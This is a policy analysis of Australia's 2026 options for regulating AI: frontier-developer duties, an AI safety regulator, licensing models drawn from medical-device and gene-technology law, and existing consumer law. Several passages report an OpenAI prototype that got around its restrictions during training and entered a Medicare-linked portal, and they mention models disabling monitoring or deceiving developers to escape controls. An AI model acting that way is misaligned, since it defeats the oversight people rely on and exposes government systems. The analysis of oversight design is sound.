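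Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would make agencies disclose where they automate decisions, let staff override high-risk ones and give people a quick review. The heads of the Council on the Ageing and the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations have called for similar protections. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, but this one is more specific than anything ministers have promised.

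### Outdated lists and risks in the model

A list of high-risk uses can go out of date quickly. One written before AI agents became common might include credit scoring and CV scanning but leave out software that makes purchases by itself. The committee's mix of principles and examples would avoid most of this problem, because a use could be high-risk without being on the list.

The drawback is less certainty. Each organisation would have to classify its own systems, and earlier submissions recorded by Parliament of Australia warned that self-assessment can underestimate risk. Industry worried that risk would be overestimated, and the Australian Information Industry Association, or AIIA (2024), wanted a whitelist of beneficial uses, such as cyber defence. Exempting cyber defence looks less safe after the hacking incidents of 2026, because a model that can find weaknesses for defenders can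 also find them for attackers.

Rules based on use have a bigger problem with dangers that do not depend on what a deployer does. In the Medicare incident, for example, classifying the agency's own uses of AI would not have protected its portal.

The department anticipated this sort of risk, so it put general-purpose models in their own category. Developers of these models would have had to test them for dangerous capabilities, however customers planned to use them. The European Union's AI Act also has rules for both uses and models. But a separate law could impose such duties on developers without regulating every high-risk use.

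Listing the models as high-risk also creates uncertainty for small users. The proposals paper does not make clear whether a café that uses a chatbot to write its menus would be deploying high-risk AI. If so, the law would burden the harmless uses it was supposed to leave alone. Otherwise, the listing would matter mainly to developers.

### Support in 2026

The government no longer wants this law. In April, it responded to the committee's first three recommendations by keeping to existing laws, as the Productivity Commission had urged. It has also replaced the ten guardrails in its voluntary guidance with six practices, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*.

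Some academics still defend the proposal. In *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, Fraser (2026) complained that the government had dropped two and a half years of consultation and expert advice "with almost no explanation".

However, Fraser does not insist on reviving the 2024 package. He wants a better-funded and more independent AI Safety Institute, with stronger powers to hold both providers and deployers accountable. He also thinks the digital duty of care, which the government first committed to in late 2024, could serve some of the package's purposes because it could apply to many kinds of AI without a list of uses.

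## The case for duties on frontier developers and a safety regulator

A law on high-risk uses relies on the organisation that deploys an AI system, but some failures happen before deployment. The OpenAI model that entered the Medicare-linked portal in June 2026 was a prototype, and The Straits Times reported that it got around its restrictions during training.

The plan Albanese announced on 10 November therefore puts its duties on developers. So far the government has described each duty in about a sentence. Their cost to developers and their effect depend mostly on details the government has yet to settle.

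### What the six duties would involve

Developers would have to maintain **security controls** through every stage of development and deployment. They would have to stop outsiders from stealing a model, for example by limiting which staff can copy its trained parameters. They would also have to stop the model from reaching systems it should not, by testing it in isolation and monitoring what it does. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee in October that the company had added monitoring of this kind. According to Xinhua, staff can now halt training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not.

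The government has not said whether controls must meet a fixed standard or only be reasonable. Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor or recall the copies that other people run. They could find it impossible to meet a duty that continues through deployment, unless the bill ends the duty at release or restricts the release itself.

**Managing serious risks.** This duty, as So describes it, is to flag and mitigate major risks linked to a model. A developer would probably list the ways its model could do great harm, such as helping someone attack a power grid, and test how capable the model is of each. It would then add safeguards or withhold the model from release.

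The bill will need to define "major". California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, sets the threshold at a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Medicare breach was far below that threshold, and Albanese called its direct implications minor. If Australia copied the Californian definition, this duty would not cover the kind of event that prompted the plan. The government also has to decide who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If developers do, the least cautious will be able to comply while taking risks that others would reject.

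**Rapid incident notification.** To comply, a developer would need to notice an incident, have someone responsible for reporting it and know whom in government to tell. OpenAI reported the June breach in September, by writing to a general inbox. White reports that Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, wants reporting to happen "immediately", but the government has announced no deadline. A deadline that runs from discovery would still allow a company to take two months to discover what its model did.

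It is also unclear which incidents developers would have to report. The announced duty covers cybersecurity incidents, but the review that followed the breach suggested reporting "misaligned" behaviour as well, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. A model that switches off its own monitoring inside the developer's laboratory is misaligned, but may not have breached anyone's security. The government also has to decide whether developers must report incidents that affect only other countries. There is a good argument that they should, since Australians may be using the same model.

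Accounts of the **independent evaluation** duty differ slightly. Xinhua and So describe companies allowing an outside assessment, while White describes them introducing one, which could mean choosing and paying the assessor. The first reading seems more accurate, because officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The institute already works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*. A legal duty would mean developers could no longer decline to be assessed.

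A developer would have to give the testers access to the model, and perhaps to versions without the usual safeguards. The government has not said whether this must happen before release, or what happens if the institute finds something dangerous. Unless the developer must act on a bad result, the test will mainly produce information. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, doubts that there will be enough qualified testers, and its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where they are in the plan.

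In a **published safety framework**, a developer explains how it governs, tests and secures its models. Publishing one is probably the cheapest duty, because California has required it of large frontier developers since January 2026. The main question is whether an Australian regulator could reject a weak framework. California relies on the developer's own promises. It can fine a developer for breaking its framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

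**Adapting to updated standards.** Developers would have to respond as rules change with the technology. This makes sense because a test can be obsolete within a year, but companies would be accepting obligations that nobody has written yet. If ministers write them by regulation, either house of Parliament can normally disallow the result. The regulator could move faster by issuing technical standards itself, but with less scrutiny. In either case, it would help to have the continuing inquiry proposed in the parliamentary committee's October letter, which could quickly review new AI regulation.

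### The regulator and OpenAI's response

The regulator could act against companies that breach their safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government quickly. White adds that it would monitor compliance. The AI Safety Institute would do the testing.

That division may lead developers to speak more openly, since the testers could not fine them. But the regulator would depend on an institute inside the industry department, which is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. The government has not said where the regulator itself would sit, what its budget would be or whether it could demand documents.

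The penalties are described as "significant", but no amount is given. According to So, the regulator could set them, while Information Age refers to the regulator enforcing them. Enforcement is the more usual role in Australia, where regulators generally ask a court to impose large civil penalties. The government is separately considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

OpenAI said it would work with the government on drafting the legislation and was studying the proposed measures, according to So. Kwon had already told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the one in June. That support is useful, but incident reporting is one of the easier duties. It is a small burden compared with opening an unreleased model to government testers, which neither statement commits OpenAI to accept.

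### The parliamentary committee's recommendations

Both houses set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) told businesses that the committee's recommendations might shape how Australia governs AI for years. The committee's first advice was the October letter, which proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and immediately reviewing the protections on the government's own data. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's concern about interference. If the accusation is right, the letter is weaker evidence that Parliament reached the government's view independently.

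Placing resident experts inside companies would go further than any of the six duties. An evaluator sees the model a developer hands over, at a time both sides know about. A resident expert could also see a failed test or an incident that managers would prefer to call a bug. But the expert would need access to trade secrets and might gradually adopt the company's view.

The committee's final report, in November, backed the proposed AI safety regulator, Dynamic Business reports. It also recommended conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Those conditions would not apply to a model trained in California and sold in Australia, so they could supplement the six duties but not replace them.

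David Pocock, an independent senator, disagreed with the major parties in a 69-page dissenting report. He thought the committee's recommendations left out or did too little about several issues of public concern, and that Labor and the Coalition were "not taking the risks of AI seriously". CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, describes his detailed proposals on data centres and copyright, including a 5% levy on data centre revenue and a pause on new approvals. His general demand for stricter safeguards applies to frontier models too, but the data centre and copyright proposals would not make a model safer.

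### Comparable rules overseas

California, New York and the European Union have already passed laws on frontier developers, so Albanese's description of Australia as "a first mover in this space" overstates its position on such laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the act's reporting deadline with California's. The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market.

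Britain has no equivalent law, but on 18 November a House of Commons committee published a list of what such a law should contain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the British arrangements.

| | Safety framework | Incident reports | Independent evaluation | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia's plan | Publish and maintain | "Rapidly" | Compulsory, by the AI Safety Institute | Not announced |
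| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow one | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Not compulsory | US$1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers publish one | 72 hours | Not compulsory | US$1 million for a first violation |
| EU, AI Act | Companies that sign the code of practice write one for the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Developers must test, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
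| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Wants safety evidence before release | Wants mandatory reporting | Wants independent checks and legal powers of access | No current penalty regime to compare |

The EU's rules are the closest to the Australian plan. They directly require developers to reduce systemic risks and protect their models from attack, whereas California mainly requires developers to explain how they do so and to follow the approach they describe. Australia would also go further than either American state by making evaluation by a government body compulsory.

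For a developer with revenue of US$20 billion, the maximum fine would be US$600 million in Europe, but only US$1 million for a single violation in California. A company of that size could treat the Californian fine as a business expense. Whether Australia sets its fines as a fixed sum or a share of revenue will therefore be a better guide to how serious the plan is than the word "significant".

### Who counts as a frontier developer

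All of this applies only to companies the law defines as frontier developers, and the government has yet to set a threshold. Legislators elsewhere have mostly started with the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

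Computing power is an attractive test because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Regulators can then prepare, and most companies know at once that the law does not apply to them. But computing power measures what goes into a model, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

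*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, which is below even the European threshold.

Anthropic could still be a frontier developer under California's law if it has trained any model above the compute threshold. But duties that apply model by model would not cover models below the threshold, however capable they were. Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high. An Australian regulator could not rely on public estimates, and would have to ask the developer how much compute it had used.

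Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts. California and New York reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above US$500 million, which spares start-ups and universities. But a developer's revenue doesn't show how dangerous its model is, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers could release a dangerous open-weight model and stay outside the law. If Australia counted only revenue earned in Australia, the threshold might exclude nearly every developer.

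A test based on capability would cover the abilities that worry people, such as breaking into secure networks, and would not go out of date as training became more efficient. But a developer cannot be sure what a model can do until it has trained and tested it, which is too late for duties meant to govern training. Testers can also miss an ability, and companies would have a reason to search less thoroughly.

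In the EU, a computing threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. A similar approach would suit Australia, with a low computing threshold to identify companies early and a power to add others when tests justify it. The duties should apply to the developer and cover every advanced model it trains, including those it never releases. Otherwise, they might not cover the prototype that entered the Medicare-linked portal.

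A definition based on being among the best "of its time" would also stop covering last year's best model as the frontier moved, although that model had become no safer. It might even be more dangerous by then, because more people would have access to it.

### Is the plan too weak, or unnecessary?

*Guardrails for growth* is a useful checklist for anyone who thinks the plan is too weak. The six duties do not clearly cover four of the British committee's ten gaps: a power to stop a dangerous model, stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, liability and redress, and protection for whistleblowers. The first two matter most for open-weight models, because a fine may deter the next release, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

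Defenders of the plan can argue that the government has announced only headings, not a bill, so there is time to add what is missing. They can also argue that a regulator needs test results and incident reports to make sound decisions about stopping anything. That is a reason to start with the six duties, but not to leave out a stop power. Without one, a regulator that learned from an evaluation that a model was dangerous could only wait for a breach to penalise. Whistleblower protection would be simpler to add, and California already has it.

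The opposite objection is that the duties are unnecessary. Anyone who accepts the Productivity Commission's reasoning could say that the government should first show why existing law fails. In August 2025 the advocacy group Australians for AI Safety published a survey of experts on that question. Its *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 80% thought the government's measures inadequate against unauthorised actions by AI agents, and 86% thought them inadequate against misuse of open-weight models. The group was campaigning for new law, and a survey of opinion cannot show what a court would decide. But one of the risks in the survey, unauthorised action by an AI agent, occurred ten months later in the Medicare breach.

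A stronger version of this objection is that California and the EU already regulate the same few companies, so Australia would benefit from their laws without passing its own. This is largely true of published frameworks, because anyone in Australia can read a document that California requires developers to publish. It is much less true of incident reports, which developers send to Californian or European authorities that have no general duty to pass them on to Australia.

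California might not have received a report of the Medicare breach anyway. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, although it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Australia could reduce the duplication by accepting a framework written to meet Californian or EU rules. It could then concentrate its own rules on incident notification and access for testers, where it gets the least from foreign law.

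## The case for approval before deployment

Under the six duties announced in November, a developer might be able to release a model before the AI Safety Institute had assessed it, or keep selling it after a bad result. People who favour approval want the law to require developers to satisfy an authority before anyone in Australia could use the model. Australia already requires approval for pacemakers, genetically modified crops and new models of car, many of which come from foreign companies.

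### From a register to a ban

A requirement to deal with the government before release can be light or strict. The table shows the typical form of five designs, which a real law could combine.

| Design | Who must act, and when | Evidence | Who decides | How permission ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Developer, before first offering a model in Australia | Details of the company and model, and a local contact | Regulator checks only that the form is complete | Regulator removes a company that gives false or outdated details |
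| Notification | Developer, a set number of days before release | Summary of abilities, tests and safeguards | Developer, unless the regulator can object in time | There is no permission to withdraw, so the regulator needs a separate stop power |
| Mandatory evaluation | Developer, once a model passes a computing or capability threshold | Access to the model and its test results | Testers report, and the law says whether a bad result blocks release | Through a stop power, if the law includes one |
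| Licence with conditions | Developer or its local representative, before training, supply or both | A full case that the risks are manageable, including security and plans for updates | Regulator, using a test set by statute | Regulator suspends, changes or cancels the licence, usually subject to appeal |
| Prohibition | Nobody can apply | Only proof that a system falls outside the ban | Parliament, when it defines the ban | Not applicable |

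Even registration could have given OpenAI a named contact to tell about the Medicare breach, instead of a general inbox.

The biggest step is from requiring evaluation to requiring a licence, because it changes what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Under an evaluation rule, the developer can still release the model, because the regulator has to find a danger before it can object. A licence requirement prevents release until the developer shows that the risks are manageable.

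The mandatory guardrails proposed in 2024 fell between those two, since they would have required tests before deployment but might have let developers assess themselves. The November plan is also hard to place. Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) describes standards for all frontier companies "that want to operate in Australia". That sounds like a condition of entry, but the government has not said that companies would need permission.

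### How medical software gets approval

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medicines and medical devices, including AI that meets the definition of a medical device in the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989. It has regulated software of this kind for many years (TGA 2026). The definition covers products for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease, injury or disability (Duffy 2024, *Regulation Of Software and AI*). Whether a product meets it depends on what the maker intends the product to do, which the TGA infers from evidence such as labels, instructions and advertising.

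Mallesons' *New TGA guidance on the regulation of AI-based software medical devices* (2026) gives examples of AI that counts as a medical device, including apps that diagnose melanoma from phone images and chatbots that sort patients by urgency. Booking and billing software normally does not count. AI scribes, which turn a consultation into notes, are not devices if they only transcribe, but some have started to suggest diagnoses and treatments, which may make them devices (GovTech Review, *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*, 2025).

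Suppose a Danish company makes a melanoma app. Nobody can lawfully supply it in Australia until it is on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods. The applicant is the *sponsor*, a business in Australia that imports or supplies the product. It may be the manufacturer's own subsidiary. The sponsor must be able to get the technical evidence from the manufacturer, and the TGA will pursue the sponsor if something goes wrong. The company can't avoid this by running the app from abroad because, according to the regulatory consultancy RegDesk, the location of the servers is irrelevant.

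The evidence required depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. *Software & AI*, an unofficial guide to the device rules, puts software in Class III if an error could lead to death or severe deterioration, Class IIb for other serious conditions and Class IIa for non-serious ones. The class drops by one if the software only makes a recommendation to a health professional. A melanoma app would therefore probably be Class III if it were for the public and Class IIb if it only advised dermatologists.

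For Class IIa and above, the manufacturer needs certification of its quality management system, which means an auditor has examined how the company designs, tests and corrects its products. It also has to show that the app is safe and does what it claims, which would include showing how many melanomas it misses and whether it works on different skin tones. Duffy says that the TGA accepts evidence from comparable overseas regulators and that its framework is aligned with the European one, so the Danish company could reuse much of its European file.

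After approval, the sponsor must still report a serious threat to public health within 48 hours, a death or serious injury within 10 days, and an event that could have caused either within 30 days. The TGA can suspend or cancel the entry, which makes further supply unlawful. Medical software is one of the TGA's 12 enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, according to *Healthcare software* (Williams, Teague and colleagues, 2026).

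Two parts of this system would suit frontier AI well. A local sponsor would give the regulator a company with Australian assets to hold responsible, and the quality audit covers how the manufacturer works as well as the finished product.

The definition of a medical device would transfer badly to general AI models. A chatbot is not a device if its developer claims no medical purpose, even if many people ask it for medical advice. Testing would also be harder, because a trial can show that an app detects melanoma but can't cover everything that people might do with a frontier model. There would be less overseas evidence to draw on, since neither California nor the European Union approves these models before release.

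The TGA has itself had some trouble regulating AI. Its head, Tony Lawler, said in AusDoc's *AI and the TGA* that AI "defies regulation under the same paradigm as previous therapeutic goods" because it can change after approval, though he thought the device rules were working adequately.

### Gene technology and cars

The Gene Technology Act 2000 applies earlier in a product's life. It prohibits making, breeding, supplying or possessing a genetically modified organism except through a permitted pathway. In the 2025 law review article *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, Yusoff calls this a "process trigger" because the duty begins when someone uses the technique, whatever organism results. An AI law built this way would apply from the start of training.

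An applicant needs a licence from the Gene Technology Regulator to release an organism into the environment. The regulator writes a risk assessment and management plan, typically 40 to 80 pages, and consults a technical committee, other agencies and the public before deciding. Work in a sealed laboratory can qualify for a simpler process if the risk is low. Committees inside universities and companies oversee most of that work.

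According to Yusoff, the regulator does not consider an organism's economic benefits at any stage, whereas the TGA weighs benefits against risks. Lawmakers would have to choose between these tests for AI, and their choice could decide whether a model that is very useful to both hospitals and hackers is approved.

The gene technology scheme is a precedent for licensing a technology while its risks are uncertain, and for treating contained work differently from release. But it depends on the organism being in Australia, where an inspector can visit the laboratory, and most frontier models are trained overseas.

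Under the Road Vehicle Standards Act 2018, a manufacturer or importer gets approval for a type of vehicle, then enters each vehicle of that type on a national register before selling it. Approving a design once and admitting every copy would also make sense for AI. The comparison is weaker on testing. A laboratory can measure a car's braking distance and get much the same result the next day, but there is no agreed equivalent for showing that a frontier model is safe.

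### Who wants approval in Australia

*Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for approval before deployment. It was a submission to a government consultation by the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research group. The institute opposed sorting all AI uses into risk tiers and thought existing laws, with some updating, could handle most of them. It made an exception for frontier models because dangerous abilities could emerge in training without anyone intending them. Developers of these models, it argued, should have to show that they "pose no danger to public safety if released", as makers of drugs and genetically modified organisms do. The institute wanted global safety standards and suggested national licensing as one way to enforce them.

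Read literally, that test would block every frontier model. The same submission argues that testers cannot be sure of finding every dangerous ability, so no developer could prove that its model posed no danger. The gene technology test is more workable, because it requires only that the risks be manageable.

Powles and Yusoff (2024), in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, proposed a regulator whose only mission would be to protect people and the environment. It would have expert committees and public consultation, and would keep oversight of every use while exempting those it found low-risk. They complained that the 2024 guardrails offered "no oversight, no consequences, no refusal, no redress". They were right about refusal but exaggerated the rest, since one of the government's options was an AI Act with a regulator to enforce it.

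More recently, the Australian Financial Review commentary *AI regulation in Australia must compel information from artificial intelligence companies* (April 2026) argued that Australian regulators should vet frontier models before release. It was responding to the staggered release of powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which it said showed how much Australia depended on decisions made in San Francisco. simplythought's *A Response to Proposals for AI Legislation in Australia*, an earlier reply to the 2024 consultation by a member of the public, went further. It proposed regulating only the development and first deployment of frontier models, and broadly opposed regulating AI after that.

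Other groups share the concern but propose different measures. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of the 2024 submission by the Australian advocacy group Good Ancestors, supports "meaningful obligations" on frontier developers but does not mention a licence. The group's *Australian AI Policy White Paper* suggests a global treaty that could cap AI capability, which is close to prohibition but would need other countries to agree. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a digital rights group, wanted certain applications of AI banned under an "unacceptable risk" category. None of these proposals calls for Australia to ban frontier models on its own, or treats registration or notification alone as enough.

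The 2026 parliamentary committee came closest to officially endorsing conditional permission. According to Xinhua, the committee recommended in its October letter that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. This condition would not cover models trained overseas.

### Which updates need fresh approval?

Suppose the regulator licenses a model that writes text and computer code, after testing whether it could help someone hack a network or build a weapon. The developer then updates it every month. Requiring a new licence for every update would keep the available version permanently out of date, but if no update needed one, the model in use would soon no longer be the one the regulator had tested and licensed.

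Existing regulators offer two ways to handle this. The TGA has consulted on letting manufacturers submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will control them. If the TGA approved the plan, the manufacturer could make those changes without seeking approval each time. The Medical Republic's *TGA giving AI updates a longer leash* reports that the draft limits such plans to "relatively low risk manageable changes". The gene technology regulator separates changes that need only a variation to a licence from those that need a new licence. It has 90 working days (about four months) to decide on a variation, according to OGTR's *Requesting changes to your GMO licence*.

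For the licensed model, a sensible division might look like this:

| Change | What the developer would do |
| --- | --- |
| Cheaper servers or a new screen layout | Keep a record |
| Monthly retraining within agreed limits | Run the tests in the approved plan, send in the results and release |
| Urgent repair of a security flaw | Release at once and report within days |
| Web browsing, or the power to run code or make payments | Apply for a variation, with new tests |
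| Weaker safeguards for selected customers | Apply for a variation |
| A much more capable model under the same name | Apply for a new licence |
| Publication of the model's parameters | Apply for a new licence, with the strictest review |

New tools are easy to overlook because they don't change the model itself. A model without tools can write a program that breaks into a network, but a person has to run it. If the model can also run code and browse the web, it might carry out the whole attack. The AI scribe that starts to suggest diagnoses is a milder case.

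Customers also add tools. The invented bank, for example, could connect the model to its payments system without telling the developer. The licence could limit which kinds of tools the developer's terms let customers add, but the law would also need to make the bank responsible for the tools it adds.

The agreed limits have to measure change from the approved version. Say that version scores 40 out of 100 on a hacking test, and a gain of five points requires a variation. If the developer compares each monthly update only with the one before, updates that each add two points never reach the limit, even though the model scores 64 after a year. If the developer compares them with the approved version, the third update is six points higher and needs a variation.

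### Delay and capture

Industry objected to early regulation well before the November plan. The industry group AIIA warned in 2024 that over-regulating general-purpose AI in its infancy could stifle innovation. ITIF, an American think tank, objected more broadly in its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) that acting too early meant writing rules for hypothetical risks. The Medicare breach has since weakened the claim that the risks are hypothetical.

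Delay is still a serious problem. The OGTR has 150 working days (about seven months) to decide on a limited and controlled release, or 170 if it identifies a significant risk. UNSW warns its researchers that a release licence can take up to two years. By then, developers would probably have replaced the AI model under review. Merchant writes in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* that Australia depends on American models, so it would have no equivalent to use in the meantime. The wait could also weaken security, because foreign attackers would have the new model while Australian defenders did not.

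A licence unique to Australia would also go against the Productivity Commission's preference for following international rules. The commission's *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate* adds that developers will already have to meet the rules of the European Union and other big markets.

Supporters can reply that the number of applications would be manageable. Yusoff counts 944 applications for the gene regulator's two main licence types since 2001, or about 40 a year. Because there are so few frontier developers, a licence limited to their models might produce a similar number. A licence for every high-risk use of AI would produce far more. The government has estimated that about 650 AI companies are headquartered in Australia, and foreign suppliers would add to that.

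Regulators can also relax rules as they learn. In 2011, many gene therapy trials moved from licensing to review by in-house committees. Yusoff cites experts who call the change "instrumental" in attracting trials to Australia. The government now proposes more pathways, from self-assessment against a register to licences with time limits of up to 400 days (Australian Department of Health, *Summary of Authorisation Pathways*).

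But the reform behind that proposal began with a review in 2017, and the Australian Government's *Proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* still lists introducing the bill in Parliament as a remaining step. Rules for AI would need to change faster than that. Yusoff also concedes that a scheme like this would "likely curb innovation and uptake" of AI, although Yusoff and Powles had said in their 2024 article that regulating a promising technology saves innovation.

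Delay is therefore a strong objection to copying the gene scheme for each new model. It is a weaker objection to a review that lasts perhaps 30 days at most and starts while the developer is still doing its own tests. Parliament would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Automatic approval would reward developers for submitting evidence that is late or poorly organised, while automatic refusal would bring back the delay.

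Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, could happen in two ways. The regulator might rely on developers for its staff and knowledge, or the cost of a licence might protect large companies from smaller rivals. The Gradient Institute warned about the second, saying that standards should not help the leading laboratories cement their position. Exempting developers below a computing threshold would reduce that risk, though a new company would still face the cost just as it became a serious competitor.

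The gene scheme has some protection against the first kind of capture. Ministers stay out of individual applications, the technical committee must include a layperson, and the regulator publishes its risk plans and reasons. The regulator can also call on biologists in universities and hospitals. An AI regulator would find fewer independent experts, because much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies that build them.

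The gene scheme also relies on self-regulation more than Powles and Yusoff's criticism of the guardrails might suggest. Its 231 in-house committees handle most of the nearly 15,000 low-risk activities approved since 2001, and the regulator has never prosecuted one of them. That may mean the committees do their job well, or that the regulator is reluctant to act.

### Open-weight models and use before release

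A regulator can order a developer to switch off a hosted model for Australian users, but not the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so licensing an open-weight model gives the regulator much less control once it is released. This could be a reason to check these models more carefully before release, as the gene regulator does with organisms that nobody could recall from the environment, though opponents see it as a reason against licensing. A check also works only if the developer applies for one, and a foreign laboratory with no business in Australia could publish its model without applying, leaving Australians free to download it.

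Models can also do damage before their developers would seek approval to release them. A licence needed only for deployment in Australia would not have covered the OpenAI prototype behind the Medicare breach. Gene technology law avoids this gap by covering laboratory work as well as release, but Australia could not easily license a training run in California.

Australia could license the company instead. The TGA's rules already require an audit of how a device manufacturer works, wherever it is based. Australia could require any developer that wants to sell frontier models there to keep its unreleased models contained and to report any that escape. If the developer broke those conditions, Australia could suspend its right to sell all its models. That would have given OpenAI a reason to prevent the breach and to report it sooner, if it cared enough about its Australian sales.

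## What consumer, privacy, liability and workplace law already require

Whether Australia needs new AI laws depends partly on how much its existing laws cover. They deal fairly well with an AI model that makes mistakes in a tax return, but hardly at all with one that could help someone attack a power grid.

Suppose an accounting firm in Brisbane pays an American developer A$1,000 a month for an AI agent that prepares and lodges tax returns. The agent claims A$20,000 of somebody else's expenses in the return of one client, a self-employed electrician. It also emails the electrician's file, including a tax file number and bank details, to a stranger. The Australian Taxation Office corrects the return and asks for A$6,000 in unpaid tax.

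The electrician owed that A$6,000 anyway, so nobody has to compensate them for it. Their losses are A$400 in interest, A$1,100 for another accountant to fix the return, A$300 for new identity documents, and some distress. Under tax law, a client usually avoids penalties if they gave a registered tax agent full information and the agent was careless but not reckless.

### Misleading conduct and consumer guarantees

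The Australian Consumer Law (ACL) applies to almost every business that sells to the public. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces it nationally, alongside state and territory agencies. Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found that the ACL's general principles already suit most of the risks AI poses to consumers.

The ACL prohibits misleading conduct in trade or commerce, and a business can break this rule without being at fault. If the firm told the electrician that the return was correct, it probably broke the rule, even if it had good reason to trust the agent. Some participants in the review feared that the rule would discourage small businesses from using AI, because AI systems sometimes make things up. Treasury kept the rule, reasoning that businesses must make sure their technology is fit for purpose.

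A business can also mislead customers by staying silent, but only if they could reasonably expect it to mention the missing fact. A shop's chatbot can recommend a fridge without saying that a rival sells it for less, unless the shop has let customers believe that the chatbot compares prices everywhere. Subtle persuasion is harder to challenge, because it is harder to prove that an advertisement exploited someone's mood than that a statement was false.

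The ACCC has taken companies to court over an algorithm and an AI product, though neither case concerns false information generated by a model. The hotel comparison site Trivago claimed to help people find the best price, but its rankings favoured booking sites that paid it more. The ACCC won that case, and in 2022 the Federal Court ordered Trivago to pay penalties. In 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft over its AI assistant, Copilot. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning a third option. The maximum penalty is A$50 million per breach, or up to 30% of adjusted turnover if the court cannot calculate the benefit, according to RTTNews' *Australia sues Microsoft over misleading AI linked price hikes for 365 subscriptions*.

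Individuals can also sue, but losing is expensive. *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* (Carolino, 2026) describes a man who sued Microsoft over three emails about a browser-security idea. The court found he had no reasonable prospect of showing that the emails were misleading, and ordered him to pay Microsoft's costs.

The electrician has a simpler claim under the **consumer guarantees**, which require services to be fit for their purpose and provided with due care and skill. A customer who wants a refund or a corrected return has to show only that something went wrong, not why, which helps when nobody can explain what an AI agent did. To recover further losses, such as the A$1,100, the electrician must prove that the failure caused them, which should be easy here.

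In practice, many people with good claims get no remedy. In a 2023 survey cited by Treasury, 31% of consumers who had acted on a recent problem still had no resolution. Only 23% had settled it directly with the business.

The firm is a consumer too, since the consumer guarantees cover most business purchases under A$100,000. In a very similar example from Treasury, a small business pays A$1,000 a month for a chatbot that misleads its customers. The business is liable to those customers, but can seek a remedy from the supplier if the fault made the chatbot unfit for its purpose.

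That remedy may be small. For services that people do not normally buy for personal or household use, the ACL lets a supplier limit its liability to providing the service again or paying for someone else to do so, unless the limit is unfair or unreasonable. Most developers would put such a term in their contracts, so the firm might get little more than another month's use of the agent.

### Safety defects, and whether software counts as goods

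The ACL also makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by **safety defects**, even if the manufacturers were not careless. Goods have a safety defect if they are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The injured person doesn't need a contract with the manufacturer, so this rule could bind developers more directly than the others. The rule does not help the electrician, who lost money but was not injured.

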